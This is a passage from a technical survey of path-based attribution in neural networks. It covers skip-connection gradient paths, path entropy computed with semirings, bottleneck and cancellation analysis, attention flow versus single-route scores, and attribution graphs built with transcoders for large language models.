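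More than 95% of the paths through this network go through between 19 and 35 modules, but almost all the gradient came from the 0.45% of paths that go through only 5 to 17. Veit and colleagues calculated this by multiplying the number of paths of each length by their average gradient, so the calculation doesn't account for paths whose gradients cancel.

The exponential fall suggests that the strongest single path would usually be the one that skips every module, but that path carries only a small part of the gradient. Suppose each module reduces the gradient on a path to a quarter of its size. A path through 11 modules then has a weight of about 0.00000024, compared with 1 for the path that follows only skip connections. There are about 96 billion such 11-module paths, so if none cancel, together they have about 23,000 times the weight of the skip-only path. Most of the gradient would come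 from paths of about this length, which is close to the range that Veit and colleagues measured.

They also removed modules from the trained network while leaving the skip connections in place. Removing any one module usually made no noticeable difference, whereas removing any one layer from an older network without skip connections reduced its accuracy to chance. But removing 20 modules severely damaged performance, so the modules matter as a group even though the strongest path might bypass all of them.

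To test whether the longer paths were necessary, Veit and colleagues trained a new network with only 23 of the 54 modules active in each batch of images, so that training used mostly short paths. Its error rate was 5.96%, which was not statistically significantly different from the 6.10% of a network trained normally. Short paths were enough to train this network, though they typically went through about 11 or 12 modules.

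In many current language models, the skip connection's advantage grows with depth. These models rescale the hidden state before each attention or feed-forward step and add the step's result to the unscaled hidden state. As the additions build up, the hidden state's values vary more widely, and each later step changes them relatively little. In *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*, Muhtar, Song and colleagues (2026) trained models of this kind with 12 to 32 layers and calculated the derivatives of each layer's outputs with respect to its inputs. In deeper layers, these derivatives were closer to those of a skip connection alone, where each output depends only on the matching input, with a derivative of 1.

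In the 32-layer model, Muhtar and colleagues could replace nearly half of the layers, one at a time, with a linear function without raising the model's loss by more than 10%. Designs with fewer active connections lessened the problem. One example is a mixture of experts, which uses only some of the model's feed-forward networks for each token.

The derivatives for these models are totals over all the paths through a layer, so the skip connection doesn't dominate just because attention is divided into many weak paths. BERT rescales the hidden state after adding each step's result, so its later layers may behave differently. But in either design, when a path follows the skip connection, we learn only that the layer copied the hidden state forward, which the skip connection always does.

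### Differences between tokens

The advantage of skip connections can't explain every result in BERT. It applies to every token, so on its own it would produce the same pattern for subjects, attractors and other words. It also can't explain why the path from the subject goes through attention only in the last layer. Whether a path moves to the blank in the second layer or the sixth, it uses the skip connection in the other five layers and gets the same benefit, apart from differences in rescaling and in the feed-forward steps.

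Du and colleagues conclude that the pattern in the last layer is specific to nouns because nouns differ from the average token. The average includes the blank, which weakens this comparison. In the last layer, only the blank has a path to the prediction along its skip connection, yet the average still ran mainly through the skip connection. This is probably because the average was taken over path weights, and the blank's large weight outweighs all the others. A better test of whether nouns are special would leave out the blank and compare subjects with verbs or adjectives in the same sentences.

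Comparing subjects with attractors avoids this problem because both are nouns, and in the last layer both can affect the prediction only through keys and values. The stronger paths from subjects therefore suggest that BERT's prediction is more sensitive to subjects than to attractors, as correct agreement requires. Some of the difference could come from the nouns' positions, since Du and colleagues didn't compare subjects and attractors at matching distances from the verb.

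### Why the keys?

Du and colleagues measured how much of the path weight went through the keys, but they describe their explanation as speculation. They suggest that the path concentrates on the keys because BERT needs them to give the right amount of attention to the subject and the attractors, especially to the subject.

The formula for keys is compatible with this explanation. Moving attention towards the subject helps only if the subject's value favours the correct verb more than the average value does, so the path through the key can be strong because of information in the value. For example, the key might direct the blank's attention to the subject, while the value encodes whether the subject is singular or plural. The top gradient path could still go through the key.

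The strong result for keys could also have a more mechanical cause. Long query vectors increase the weight of every path through a key, and so does dividing the softmax into several operations, as in the two-token example. These effects could favour keys over values in any task, so the 76% is hard to interpret without a comparison. The split is more even for the average token, which is some evidence against a general preference for keys, but the blank makes up a large share of that average, so it is hard to tell.

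The experiment also didn't isolate grammatical number. Du and colleagues' path can start at any entry in the subject's vector, unlike the paths in Lu and colleagues' LSTM study, and changing that entry might affect the word's meaning or part of speech rather than its number. The strongest path through the key could therefore carry a change that makes the blank attend less to the subject, whether the subject is singular or plural.

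## Does influence run along one path or many, and where are the bottlenecks?

The top gradient path may have most of the total weight or be only slightly ahead of millions of others. To tell these cases apart, Du and colleagues also calculate an entropy, which measures how evenly the weight spreads over the paths.

### Path entropy

Let g be the weight of a path and Z the sum of |g| over all paths from a source to the output. Each path then has the share |g|/Z, and the shares add up to 1, like probabilities. The path entropy is the entropy of these shares:

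H = −Σ (|g|/Z)·log(|g|/Z) = log Z − (1/Z)·Σ |g|·log |g|.

The entropy H is zero if one path has all the weight and reaches its maximum, log N, if N paths have equal weights. *Understanding Main Path Analysis* (2025), on finding the main routes through networks without loops, defines entropy as the logarithm of the number of paths, which is the equal-weight case.

In f(x, y) = e^x + (x − y)y at x = 5 and y = 1, the two paths from y have weights −1 and 4. Their shares are 0.2 and 0.8, so the entropy H is about 0.50 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), out of a maximum of log 2, or about 0.69. Raising e to the power H gives an effective number of paths, here about 1.65 out of 2.

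The sum in the formula has one term per path, but a single backward pass can calculate it, because the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms. Du and colleagues use the expectation semiring, which they credit to Jason Eisner. An arrow with local derivative w carries the pair ⟨|w|, |w|·log |w|⟩, and the two operations are

⟨a, b⟩ ⊕ ⟨c, d⟩ = ⟨a + c, b + d⟩

⟨a, b⟩ ⊗ ⟨c, d⟩ = ⟨ac, ad + bc⟩.

Two consecutive arrows with positive derivatives u and w have the pairs (u, u log u) and (w, w log w). The second entry of their product is u·(w log w) + w·(u log u), which equals uw·log(uw), the correct term for the whole path. *Revisiting the Entropy Semiring for Neural Speech Recognition* (Chang, Hwang and Siohan, 2023) represents these pairs as dual numbers a + bε, where ε² = 0.

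For f, the pass starts with ⟨1, 0⟩ at the output. Nodes b = x − y and c = (x − y)y also get ⟨1, 0⟩, because the arrows after them have derivative 1 and log 1 is zero. Node y gets ⟨4, 5.55⟩ from the direct arrow and ⟨1, 0⟩ from the subtraction, which add up to ⟨5, 5.55⟩. So Z is 5, and H is log 5 − 5.55/5, or about 0.50.

The earlier three-stage example, with eight paths of weights from 4 to 30, needs multiplication as well. The pairs for the stages are ⟨9, 13.59⟩, ⟨4, 3.30⟩ and ⟨3, 1.39⟩, and their product is about ⟨108, 302⟩. This gives H = 1.89, which corresponds to 6.6 effective paths out of 8, and the strongest path has only 28% of the total weight.

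In a speech recognition example from Chang and colleagues, each path is one way of matching a recording to its text. For a small graph with 35 paths and 31 arrows, handling each path separately takes 280 multiplications and 34 additions, while using the semiring takes 93 multiplications and 55 additions. In long graphs the products become too small for a computer to represent, so Chang and colleagues store the logarithms of both entries. This works because probabilities never exceed 1, so −p·log p is never negative. Local derivatives can exceed 1, so a gradient graph would need a version that also tracks signs.

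### What path entropy has measured so far

Du and colleagues first checked that entropy rises with the size of the graph. In BERT, it rose with sentence length. In small networks they trained on four random numbers, with a label that depended only on whether the first exceeded 0.5, it rose with the number of hidden units. The first number consistently had higher entropy than the three irrelevant ones, so an input that matters can spread its influence more widely than one that doesn't.

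They then tested the hypothesis that harder tasks lead to higher entropy because the network needs more of its paths. They trained two-layer Transformers on artificial tasks, such as deciding whether a sequence contains every number in a given set, or counting the 1s in a sequence and sorting the count into classes. To measure difficulty, they trained each model on growing amounts of data and added up its losses along the way. They left out models with validation accuracy of 90% or less.

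The hypothesis failed. As difficulty rose, entropy seemed to fall among tasks with two possible answers, and to fall and then rise again among the counting tasks. Du and colleagues speculate that a network first concentrates its influence as a task gets harder, and beyond some point has to use more of its paths.

Du and colleagues also got a negative result on 1,000 real sentences with one to four attractors. Among sentences of similar length, the number of attractors had almost no correlation with BERT's entropy. They acknowledge that the number of attractors may be a poor measure of difficulty.

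So far, entropy has mainly reflected the size of the graph. Researchers could correct for this by dividing entropy by its maximum, as *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) does for an entropy over neurons. For paths, the maximum is the logarithm of the number of paths, which another backward pass can count. The result would still depend on how the researcher draws the graph. For example, rewriting y = 2x as y = x + x raises the entropy from zero to its maximum.

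### Finding bottlenecks

Even if the weight spreads over many paths, most of those paths may pass through the same node. A node's share of the absolute path weight is

share of v = (weight reaching v) × (weight leaving v) / Z.

The weight reaching a node v is the sum of the absolute weights of all paths from the source to v, and the weight leaving v is the corresponding sum for paths from v to the output. By the distributive law, the product of these two sums is the total absolute weight of all paths through v. One forward sweep and one backward sweep are enough to compute every node's share of the total path weight.

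In the example, a weight of 5 from y reaches the node for (x − y)y, 4 directly and 1 through the subtraction. A weight of 1 leaves the node and Z is 5, so the node's share is 5 × 1/5 = 1, which makes it a complete bottleneck. The node for x − y has a share of 1 × 1/5 = 1/5. Bottlenecks depend on the source. Nearly all the weight from x goes through the exponential, so for x the node for (x − y)y has a share of less than 1%.

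Some bottlenecks follow from the graph alone. Every path from y goes through (x − y)y, whatever the input, and every path to BERT's prediction goes through the blank's final hidden state. To find bottlenecks that come from the learned weights or the particular input, we can compare a node's share of the path weight with its share of the paths. The node for x − y is on half of the paths from y but has only a fifth of the path weight. *Understanding Main Path Analysis* similarly counts the paths through an arrow by multiplying the number of paths into it by the number out of it.

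*The Hourglass Effect in Hierarchical Dependency Networks* (2016) uses path counts to look for a small core of nodes that covers most of the paths from sources to targets. The networks it examined had such cores, but none was a perfect hourglass, in which every path goes through the core. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) uses betweenness centrality to look for hubs in graphs of a language model's computation. This measure counts how often a node lies on the shortest paths between other nodes, so it can miss a node that many slightly longer paths pass through.

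Skip connections make bottlenecks less likely. In Veit and colleagues' 54-module image classifier, half of all paths go through any given module, but the short paths that carry most of the gradient are less likely to include it. A path through 11 modules has only about a 20% chance of including a particular one, which helps explain why the network could usually do without any one of them. Removing ten modules leaves only one in 1,024 of all paths, but about 8% of the 11-module paths. The network still worked after that, but its error rate rose from about 6% to around 20%.

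### Strong paths that cancel

Entropy and node shares both ignore signs. Two paths with weights 10 and −10 add 20 to Z but nothing to the gradient, so a node can have a large share of the absolute weight but no net effect.

*Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (Liu, Ganguli and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of cancellation in a small classifier of handwritten digits. Its measure of a path's contribution is the same as Lu and colleagues' path influence. Adding the contributions of all paths through a neuron gives the neuron's own contribution. Unlike a node share, this sum keeps the signs.

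Liu and colleagues chose a neuron in the first of three hidden layers that was often active but contributed almost nothing to the score for "3" on images of threes. The neuron has 16,384 paths to that score through the two later layers. The positive paths were about as strong in total as in cases where the neuron had a large effect, but the negative paths cancelled them almost perfectly. They had looked for a neuron whose activity was weakly linked to its contribution, so this case doesn't show how common such cancellation is.

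They also report that a small fraction of the paths is enough to reconstruct the neuron's effects on all ten digits. This fraction is about 100 times smaller than the fraction of later neurons needed for the same accuracy, but those two layers have 64 times as many paths as neurons, so the number of paths needed is similar to the number of neurons needed.

A model of the mouse retina, trained to predict how cells respond to films, has two hidden layers with 16 channels each. This gives 256 routes if we add up the paths over all positions in the image. At one moment of strong firing, three routes were enough to reach a correlation of 0.95 with the pattern of light and dark to which a particular cell was responding. More routes were involved over a whole film clip. Liu and colleagues found four combinations of routes that accounted for 88% of the variation, and these had 15, 45, 59 and 70 substantial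 routes.

One experiment on a 12-layer vision Transformer sorted paths by whether they went through an attention head or bypassed the heads at each of two chosen layers. For pictures of pill bottles, paths through the heads of layer 5 carried a large share of the output. When the chosen layers were 1 and 10, nearly all of the output came from paths that bypassed the heads in both. Paths through heads in both chosen layers usually made a small net contribution, with positive and negative parts of similar size.

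Their search for the strongest paths also works on averages over several inputs, where a single backward sweep fails. For each input, a backward sweep finds the largest absolute weight of any continuation from each node. Multiplying this by the weight of the path so far and averaging over the inputs gives an upper limit on the average weight of every complete path that starts this way. The search always extends the partial path with the highest limit, and stops when it has k complete paths whose average weights no remaining limit exceeds.

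In the earlier example of two inputs, one route to a node has weights 3 and 0, the other has weights 1 and 1, and the rest of the path has weights 0 and 2. The limits are 0 for the first route and 1 for the second, so the search correctly picks the second. The method is exact, but it could take exponentially long if the limits are loose. On a laptop, it handled a network with 12 hidden layers and about 10²⁸ paths.

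Cancellation also affects how many components seem to matter in a language model. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) splits the score of a predicted token into signed contributions from individual feed-forward units and attention channels. A prediction depends on between 3,000 and 200,000 components in the 18 models studied when measured against the total of the absolute contributions, but on dozens when measured against the net contribution. In the main model, which has the design of GPT-2 small, 53 components account for 90% of the net.

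Part of this reduction is arithmetic. In the main model, the contributions against the predicted token add up to about 20 times the net, so those in favour add up to about 21 times the net. A group that reaches 90% of the net therefore has only about 4% of the total in favour. Oskin's ablation tests are better evidence that a few components are enough. Eight components still produced the same token when every other component at that position was set to zero, while eight random ones never did in 115 predictions. However, the test leaves other positions untouched, so information from earlier words is still available.

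Oskin then traced the 53 components back to the components that supply most of their input, and repeated this until there was nothing left to trace. He stopped at attention channels, because their input comes from other positions. This left him with 736 components, or 1.6% of the model. Removing a unit's eight strongest sources reduced its activation to 34% of the original, while removing eight random ones left it almost unchanged.

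Tracing sources backwards did not find a better set of components to keep than choosing those with the largest direct contributions. In 150 predictions, keeping only the traced components preserved the predicted token 60% of the time, while keeping the same number chosen by direct contribution preserved it 65% of the time. In the original GPT-2, the figures were 65% and 87%. An earlier run with 28 predictions had favoured tracing by 22 points, which Oskin attributes to the small sample.

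### Products, weakest links and resistances

So far, the strength of a path has been the product of its local derivatives. Other rules can rank the same paths differently. One scores a path by its weakest link, the smallest number on any of its arrows. Another treats each arrow's number c as a conductance in an electric circuit and adds up the resistances, 1/c, along the path, so a lower total means a stronger path.

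| Numbers on the arrows | Product | Weakest link | Summed resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 |
| 1, 1, 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 + 1 + 5 = 7 |

Scoring by product ranks the second path higher, while scoring by weakest link or summed resistance ranks the first higher. The backward sweep can find the best path under any of these rules if we change its two operations.

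For local derivatives, the chain rule gives a reason to use the product, because a small change is multiplied by each derivative in turn. The other two rules, weakest link and resistance, also depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. In a network with ReLU units, we can multiply a unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10 without changing the output. If the arrows into and out of the unit were both 0.5, they become 5 and 0.05. Their product is still 0.25, but the weakest link falls from 0.5 to 0.05 and the resistance rises from 4 to 20.2. These two rules make more sense for numbers with a fixed scale, such as attention weights, which lie between 0 and 1.

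### Attention flow

In 2020, Samira Abnar and Willem Zuidema proposed two ways to combine attention weights across layers. Both use a graph with one node for each token in each layer. Attention rollout multiplies the weights along each path and adds up the products over all paths. Attention flow treats each weight as the capacity of a pipe and calculates the maximum flow, which is the most that could pass from an input token to the output without exceeding any capacity.

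Each route in a flow can carry no more than its weakest link allows, and routes that share a link must share its capacity. If two separate routes have weakest links of 0.3 and 0.4, the maximum flow is 0.7. If both routes go through a link of capacity 0.5, the maximum drops to 0.5. *Revisiting Negation in Neural Machine Translation* (2021) notes that in Abnar and Zuidema's tests, attention flow agreed better with input gradients than raw attention weights did. *Attention Flows for General Transformers* (Metzger, Hahn and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to models that generate text, and *Generalized Attention Flow* (Azarkhalili and Libbrecht, 2025) extended it to capacities that also use gradients.

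Oskin argues that maximum flow is the wrong tool for signed contributions. Capacities can't be negative, so the method would have to drop the signs and lose the cancellation between positive and negative contributions. Maximum flow also measures how much could get through rather than how much does. If the quantity is locally linear, overlapping paths need no special treatment because their contributions add up.

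This applies to gradient graphs. In f, the derivative from y to the product is 4 and the derivative from the product to the output is 1, so a change in y reaches the output along this path at four times its size. Treating the absolute values of the derivatives as pipe capacities would give a maximum flow of 1 from y, whereas the gradient is 3 and the absolute path weights add up to 5.

Oskin adds that the effect of removing components is not linear, because the remaining ones then compute something else. So while adding up path contributions is a sound way to divide an output, it doesn't necessarily predict what happens if we remove a path.

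### Single routes against all routes

*RIFT* (Jin, Dong and Li, 2026) tests whether the best single route or a total over all routes better predicts a token's influence. Its graph uses attention weights rather than gradients. The conductance between two tokens in neighbouring layers is half the attention weight averaged over the heads, plus 0.5 if both are the same token, to account for the skip connection. A token's RIFT score is 1 divided by the lowest summed resistance along any route from that token to the position where the model gives its answer.

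Jin and colleagues compared the scores with the effects of replacing tokens. They tested three versions of Qwen3 and one of Llama 3.2, with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters. In the artificial tasks, the model had to look up a letter in a list of records, sometimes in two steps, or recall the first of two values for a word. In the natural task, it had to copy a one-word answer from a Wikipedia paragraph. For each prompt, they replaced 12 tokens one at a time, each with two different random substitutes, and measured how much the model's preference for the answer changed.

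The table shows the average rank correlation with these effects on 576 new prompts, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. Token distance ranks tokens by how close they are to the answer position.

| Task | Prompts | RIFT | Token distance | Attention rollout | Attention flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step lookup | 283 | 0.55 | −0.11 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| Two-step lookup | 34 | 0.68 | 0.50 | −0.03 | −0.50 |
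| First of two values | 131 | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.21 | −0.04 |
| Wikipedia questions | 128 | 0.68 | −0.15 | 0.32 | 0.14 |

Jin and colleagues chose the comparisons with distance, rollout and flow before measuring any effects on these prompts, and RIFT did better in all 27. Later comparisons with other single-route scores were closer. The weakest-link score tied with RIFT in four of the nine datasets and was 0.04 to 0.06 lower in the others. The product score was significantly lower in seven, but never by more than 0.10. Using a single route therefore made more difference than how that route was scored.

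The scores that add up all routes did badly because they mostly measured position. In these models a token can only attend to itself and earlier tokens, so an early token has many more routes to the answer. In a 28-layer model, 28 routes lead to the answer position from the token just before it, and about 3 × 10²⁷ from a token 100 places back. If all the conductances were equal, a token's attention flow score would grow in proportion to its distance from the answer position and its rollout score would grow much faster, while its RIFT score would be the same at any distance. In the Qwen3 models, attention flow ranked the tokens exactly from earliest to latest in 383 of 384 prompts.

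This result may not carry over to gradient graphs. Attention weights are never negative, so the contributions of weak routes add up, while in a gradient graph some of them cancel. On the artificial tasks, Jin and colleagues also compared the scores with two gradient-based measures. RIFT did better in most datasets, but rollout matched or beat it for two of the models. When they based conductances on the size of the derivatives between hidden states, RIFT worked about as well as with attention weights in the two datasets they report, with correlations of 0.51 and 0.60.

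The tasks also favour a single route, because the model mostly has to find one token and copy it. In at least 94% of prompts, the best route from the token with the answer reached the answer position in a single step. A score that only marked the relevant words would have a correlation of 0.65 to 0.70 in the artificial tasks, higher than RIFT's. Among the other words in those tasks, RIFT's correlation was only 0.19 to 0.33, though the effects of replacing them were small and noisy. Jin and colleagues didn't test tasks in which the model has to combine evidence from many words, where summing over routes might do better.

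## How are influential paths traced in today's large language models?

Researchers usually trace influential paths in current language models through units that are larger or more meaningful than individual numbers, such as attention heads or learned features. They score the connections between these units, then look for paths in the resulting graph.

Model size is one reason to use a graph of scored connections instead of an exact max-product search. With one arrow for each learned weight, a model with 8 billion parameters has roughly 8 billion arrows per token, and an exact search would have to handle all of them. Its result would also leave out most of the influence if the strongest routes carried less than half of it, as in the LSTM and BERT studies. The graph keeps the weaker routes as well.

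Nobody appears to have published an exact search for the strongest path through a current large language model. The closest work is a search by Liu and colleagues, which was tested on networks with at most 128 neurons per layer.

### Edge attribution patching

Many methods compare the prompt under study, called the clean prompt, with a corrupt prompt that differs in one respect. For example, the clean prompt might be "The parents" and the corrupt prompt "The parent". To test the connection from component u to component v, a researcher can run the model on the clean prompt but feed v u's output from the corrupt prompt. The resulting change in the quantity of interest is the effect of that connection. Each connection tested this way requires a separate run.

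Edge attribution patching estimates all these effects from one set of gradients. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, give the formula as

s(u → v) = (x_u − x_u′) · ∂L/∂x_v,

where x_u and x_u′ are the outputs of u on the clean and corrupt prompts, L is the quantity of interest, and the gradient is taken at v's input on the clean prompt. Suppose u's output is (3, 1) on the clean prompt and (1, 0) on the corrupt one, and the gradient at v is (0.2, −0.1). The score is 2 × 0.2 + 1 × (−0.1) = 0.3, so feeding v the corrupt version should lower L by about 0.3.

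The formula omits the local derivative for the step from u to v because that derivative is 1. Transformer components add their outputs to the hidden state, so the input to v contains u's output unchanged, apart from rescaling.

A gradient at one point can misjudge the effect of a large change. The integrated-gradients version, EAP-IG, therefore averages the gradient over m points between the corrupt and clean inputs of v:

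s_IG(u → v) = (x_u − x_u′) · (1/m) Σ (over k = 1, …, m) ∂L/∂x_v at x_v′ + (k/m)(x_v − x_v′).

This takes m gradient calculations instead of one. Seth and colleagues recommend it as the default in their software library. They also include a variant, EAP-GP, that replaces the straight line between the two inputs with a route that adapts to the model's gradients and takes about twice as much computation.

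The score of an edge adds up all the paths that start with the step from u to v. The gradient at v already includes everything between v and the output, so multiplying the scores along a path doesn't give the path's weight. To calculate path weights, we need a graph in which each edge carries only the direct effect of one unit on another.

### How an attribution graph is built

Attribution graphs have edges of this kind. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed their version at Anthropic, using an 18-layer research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each graph describes one prompt, and building it takes four steps:

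1. Train a substitute for the feed-forward steps. The substitute, a cross-layer transcoder, reads the hidden state at each layer and activates a small number of features. Each feature can add to the feed-forward output of its own layer and of every later layer.
2. Run the original model on the prompt, then freeze its attention weights and the divisors it uses to rescale hidden states. Add error nodes to supply whatever part of the feed-forward outputs the features fail to reproduce.
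3. Calculate the direct effect of every active feature, input token and error node on every later feature and on the output.
4. Prune the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output.

The purpose of the first step is to obtain features that are easier to interpret than neurons. A single neuron often responds to many unrelated things. A transcoder is trained to reproduce the original outputs with as few active features as possible, and many of the resulting features match a recognisable concept. The transcoders had between 300,000 and 30 million features, with around a hundred active per token.

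Without frozen attention or error nodes, the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model led to the same next token as the original model on 50% of test prompts. The original model was right on all the test prompts, but less than 80% confident. With the error nodes, the outputs match exactly, but only because the nodes fill in the difference, so the match isn't evidence that the features work in the same way as the original neurons.

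In the third step, the edge from feature s to feature t has weight a_s·w_st, where a_s is the activation of s and w_st is how much the input to t changes per unit of a_s without the change passing through any other feature. A single edge can contain many paths, because the influence can travel from s to t through different attention heads and skip connections. With attention frozen, each head multiplies a vector by a fixed matrix and each skip connection leaves it unchanged. The weight w_st is the sum over all these paths, and a backward pass calculates it without listing them.

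The pruning step keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges responsible for about 98% of the remaining influence. This typically leaves one in 10 nodes and one in 500 edges. A pruned graph still often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues group similar features by hand before describing the main paths.

In one example, the model completes the acronym in the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph's three main paths start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each goes through features that promote the first letter of its word in the right position, then through features that promote "DAG".

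### Adding up the paths in a frozen model

After freezing, the only nonlinear step left is the threshold above which a feature becomes active. As long as no feature crosses its threshold, every feature's value is a weighted sum of earlier values. The product of the derivatives along a path then gives the exact effect of a change along that path, even if the change is large.

An example graph has an input, two features A and B, and an output. The derivatives are 0.6 from the input to A, 0.3 from A to the output, 0.5 from A to B, and 0.8 from B to the output.

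| Path | Calculation | Path weight |
|---|---|---|
| input → A → output | 0.6 × 0.3 | 0.18 |
| input → A → B → output | 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 | 0.24 |
| Total | | 0.42 |

Raising the input by 1 raises A by 0.6 and B by 0.3, so the output rises by 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 through A and 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 through B, for a total of 0.42. The path through B is the strongest, accounting for 57% of the increase.

A path's contribution is the activation of its first node times the product of the derivatives w_st along the path. The edge weights in an attribution graph are a_s·w_st, which already include the activation of each edge's source node, so multiplying them together would also bring in the activation of every intermediate feature.

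For larger graphs, we can put the derivatives into a matrix W, with the derivative from node i to node j in row i and column j. The entries of W² are then the totals over all two-step paths, those of W³ are the totals over all three-step paths, and so on. The graph has no loops, so with n nodes no path has more than n − 1 steps and Wⁿ is zero. The total over all paths is

R = W + W² + … + Wⁿ⁻¹ = (I − W)⁻¹ − I,

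where I is the identity matrix. To check the formula, multiply I − W by I + W + … + Wⁿ⁻¹. All the terms cancel except I − Wⁿ, which equals I.

In the example, the entry from the input to the output is zero in W, 0.18 in W² and 0.24 in W³, so it is 0.42 in R. The same matrix gives the total effect of A on the output as 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.7. Like ordinary backpropagation, the inverse gives totals without showing which paths they come from. The exact search for the strongest path would also work here, because every edge is a single number. But it would find the strongest path through the features of the frozen model, which may not be the strongest path through the original network.

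*Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the inverse to Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that writes out its reasoning about images. The nodes in the graph are pieces of the image and words in the question and the answer. The formula, (I − γW)⁻¹ − I, multiplies the weight of each path by γ once for every step. This discount can change which path is strongest. In our example, with γ = 0.5, the weight of the path through B falls to 0.03 and that of the shorter path to 0.045.

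In one example, an officer's cap is important evidence for the model's answer. The cap ranks 164th out of 176 image patches by its direct effect on the answer, 51st by the strongest path, and 2nd by the total over all paths. Its influence is spread over several words in the written reasoning, including "wearing" and "badge".

In Jin and colleagues' copying tasks, by contrast, single paths did better than sums over paths, perhaps because there was little spread-out evidence to add up. The cap is a single example chosen to illustrate the problem. In wider tests on six sets of visual problems, Yuan and colleagues' full method did better on average than seven others, but it also rescales the scores of image and text tokens, so the improvement can't be credited to the sum over paths alone. Their edge scores come from attention rather than gradients and are never negative, so paths can't cancel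 each other out.

### Following the largest contributions backwards

An earlier method builds only part of the graph. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained a separate transcoder for each feed-forward step in models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines what activates it, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the hidden state. At the same token, the direct contribution of an earlier feature to a later one is

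(activation of the earlier feature) × (its decoder vector · the later feature's encoder vector).

The second factor depends only on the learned weights, so it applies to every prompt. Researchers can therefore use it to study a feature without any example text. For one feature in GPT-2 small, the tokens with the largest direct effect included "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", so the feature probably responds to Eastern European surnames.

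To trace a prediction, Dunefsky and colleagues start from a late feature and find the earlier features and attention heads that contribute most to it. They discard the rest, repeat the process for each one they keep, and combine the resulting paths into a graph.

This greedy search takes little compute because it never calculates the whole graph, but the paths it discards can together carry much of the effect. In the four-node example with an input of 1, B contributes 0.24 to the output and A contributes 0.18 directly. Keeping only the largest source at each step finds the strongest path but loses the other 43% of the effect. For long prompts, Ameisen and colleagues also build their graphs piece by piece, but they expand the nodes that most influence the final output, rather than those that most influence the next node along a path.

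*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, first released in 2025, uses such graphs to detect errors in the written reasoning of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The method replaces the model's feed-forward layers with transcoders and builds a graph for each reasoning step. A classifier then learns to recognise wrong steps from summary statistics of the graph, such as the number of active features and how densely they are connected.

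The table compares this classifier with the best alternative, among methods that used the model's output probabilities or hidden states. The score is the percent chance that a method rates a random wrong step as more suspicious than a random correct one, so guessing would score 50.

| Task | Graph classifier | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 92.5 | 76.5 |
| Boolean expressions | 75.9 | 58.8 |
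| Mathematical word problems | 70.2 | 62.6 |

When set to catch 95% of the arithmetic errors, the classifier also flagged 37% of the correct steps, while the best alternative flagged 63%. The patterns that indicated an error differed from task to task. The graphs therefore contain information about errors, but because the classifier used summary statistics, the results give little evidence about whether any particular path caused an error. The paper describes the tracing as Dunefsky and colleagues' greedy search, but the code came from a later tool for attribution graphs, so it is unclear how greedy the search was.

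Researchers also read finished graphs by following the strongest edges backwards. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) does this with a graph whose nodes are parts of the model's learned weights instead of features. In one example, the model must predict "her" in a prompt about a princess who lost her crown. One of the two strongest pathways uses attention in layer 3 to carry the information that the princess is female to the next token. The other detects the verb "lost" in layer 2 and makes an object pronoun more likely.

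A less strict pruning test left only six parts, almost exactly the ones with the strongest attributions on these two pathways. These six were enough to predict "her" when "lady" replaced "princess". Here, the strongest pathways summarized a much larger graph well, but the sentence is simple and the new prompt has the same structure.

### What frozen attention leaves out

Freezing the attention weights removes every path through a query or a key. The graph still shows what information moves from one token to another, but it can't show why the model attended where it did. In the acronym example, the word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the model attends.

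An exact path product in a frozen model can give a very incomplete account of the original model. In Du and colleagues' BERT experiment, for example, freezing attention would have removed the paths through keys, which had 76% of the strongest-path weight from subjects in the last layer.

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) adds the missing information by explaining attention patterns in terms of pairs of features. Queries and keys are both sums of contributions from earlier components, so multiplying out an attention score gives one term for each pair of contributions. For example, a feature at the blank and a feature at the subject can together make the blank attend to the subject.

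*Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) keeps queries and keys as separate branches in a single graph. Without using gradients, the method divides the predicted token's score among the components that contributed to it, then repeats this step backwards to the input. At each attention head, it labels the path with the branch it takes.

Chen and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 small with sentences such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to". Earlier experiments had established three connections between types of attention head for this task, and the branch each connection uses. When they traced back from the receiving heads through the correct branch, they found the expected type of sending head in at least 95% of cases, with a median rank of 3 or better. For one of these connections, the sending heads appeared 100% of the time through queries but only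 48% through keys.

The method can recover which heads use a branch, but it can't measure how much influence each branch carries, because it always gives the query, key and value branches a third of the credit each. Components in the first layer also received a lot of credit on every prompt, including those without the task, so a high score alone doesn't show that a component is specific to the task.

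### Tracing ordinary neurons

Training transcoders takes a lot of compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate about 210 hours on one H100 graphics card for a model with 2 billion parameters and 3,844 hours for one with 9 billion. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this training by using the model's own neurons, which are the hidden units of each feed-forward layer, measured before the layer mixes them into its output.

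Their attribution method, RelP, multiplies a neuron's change in activation between two prompts by a gradient:

RelP(v) = (v(x) − v(x′)) × ∂m/∂v.

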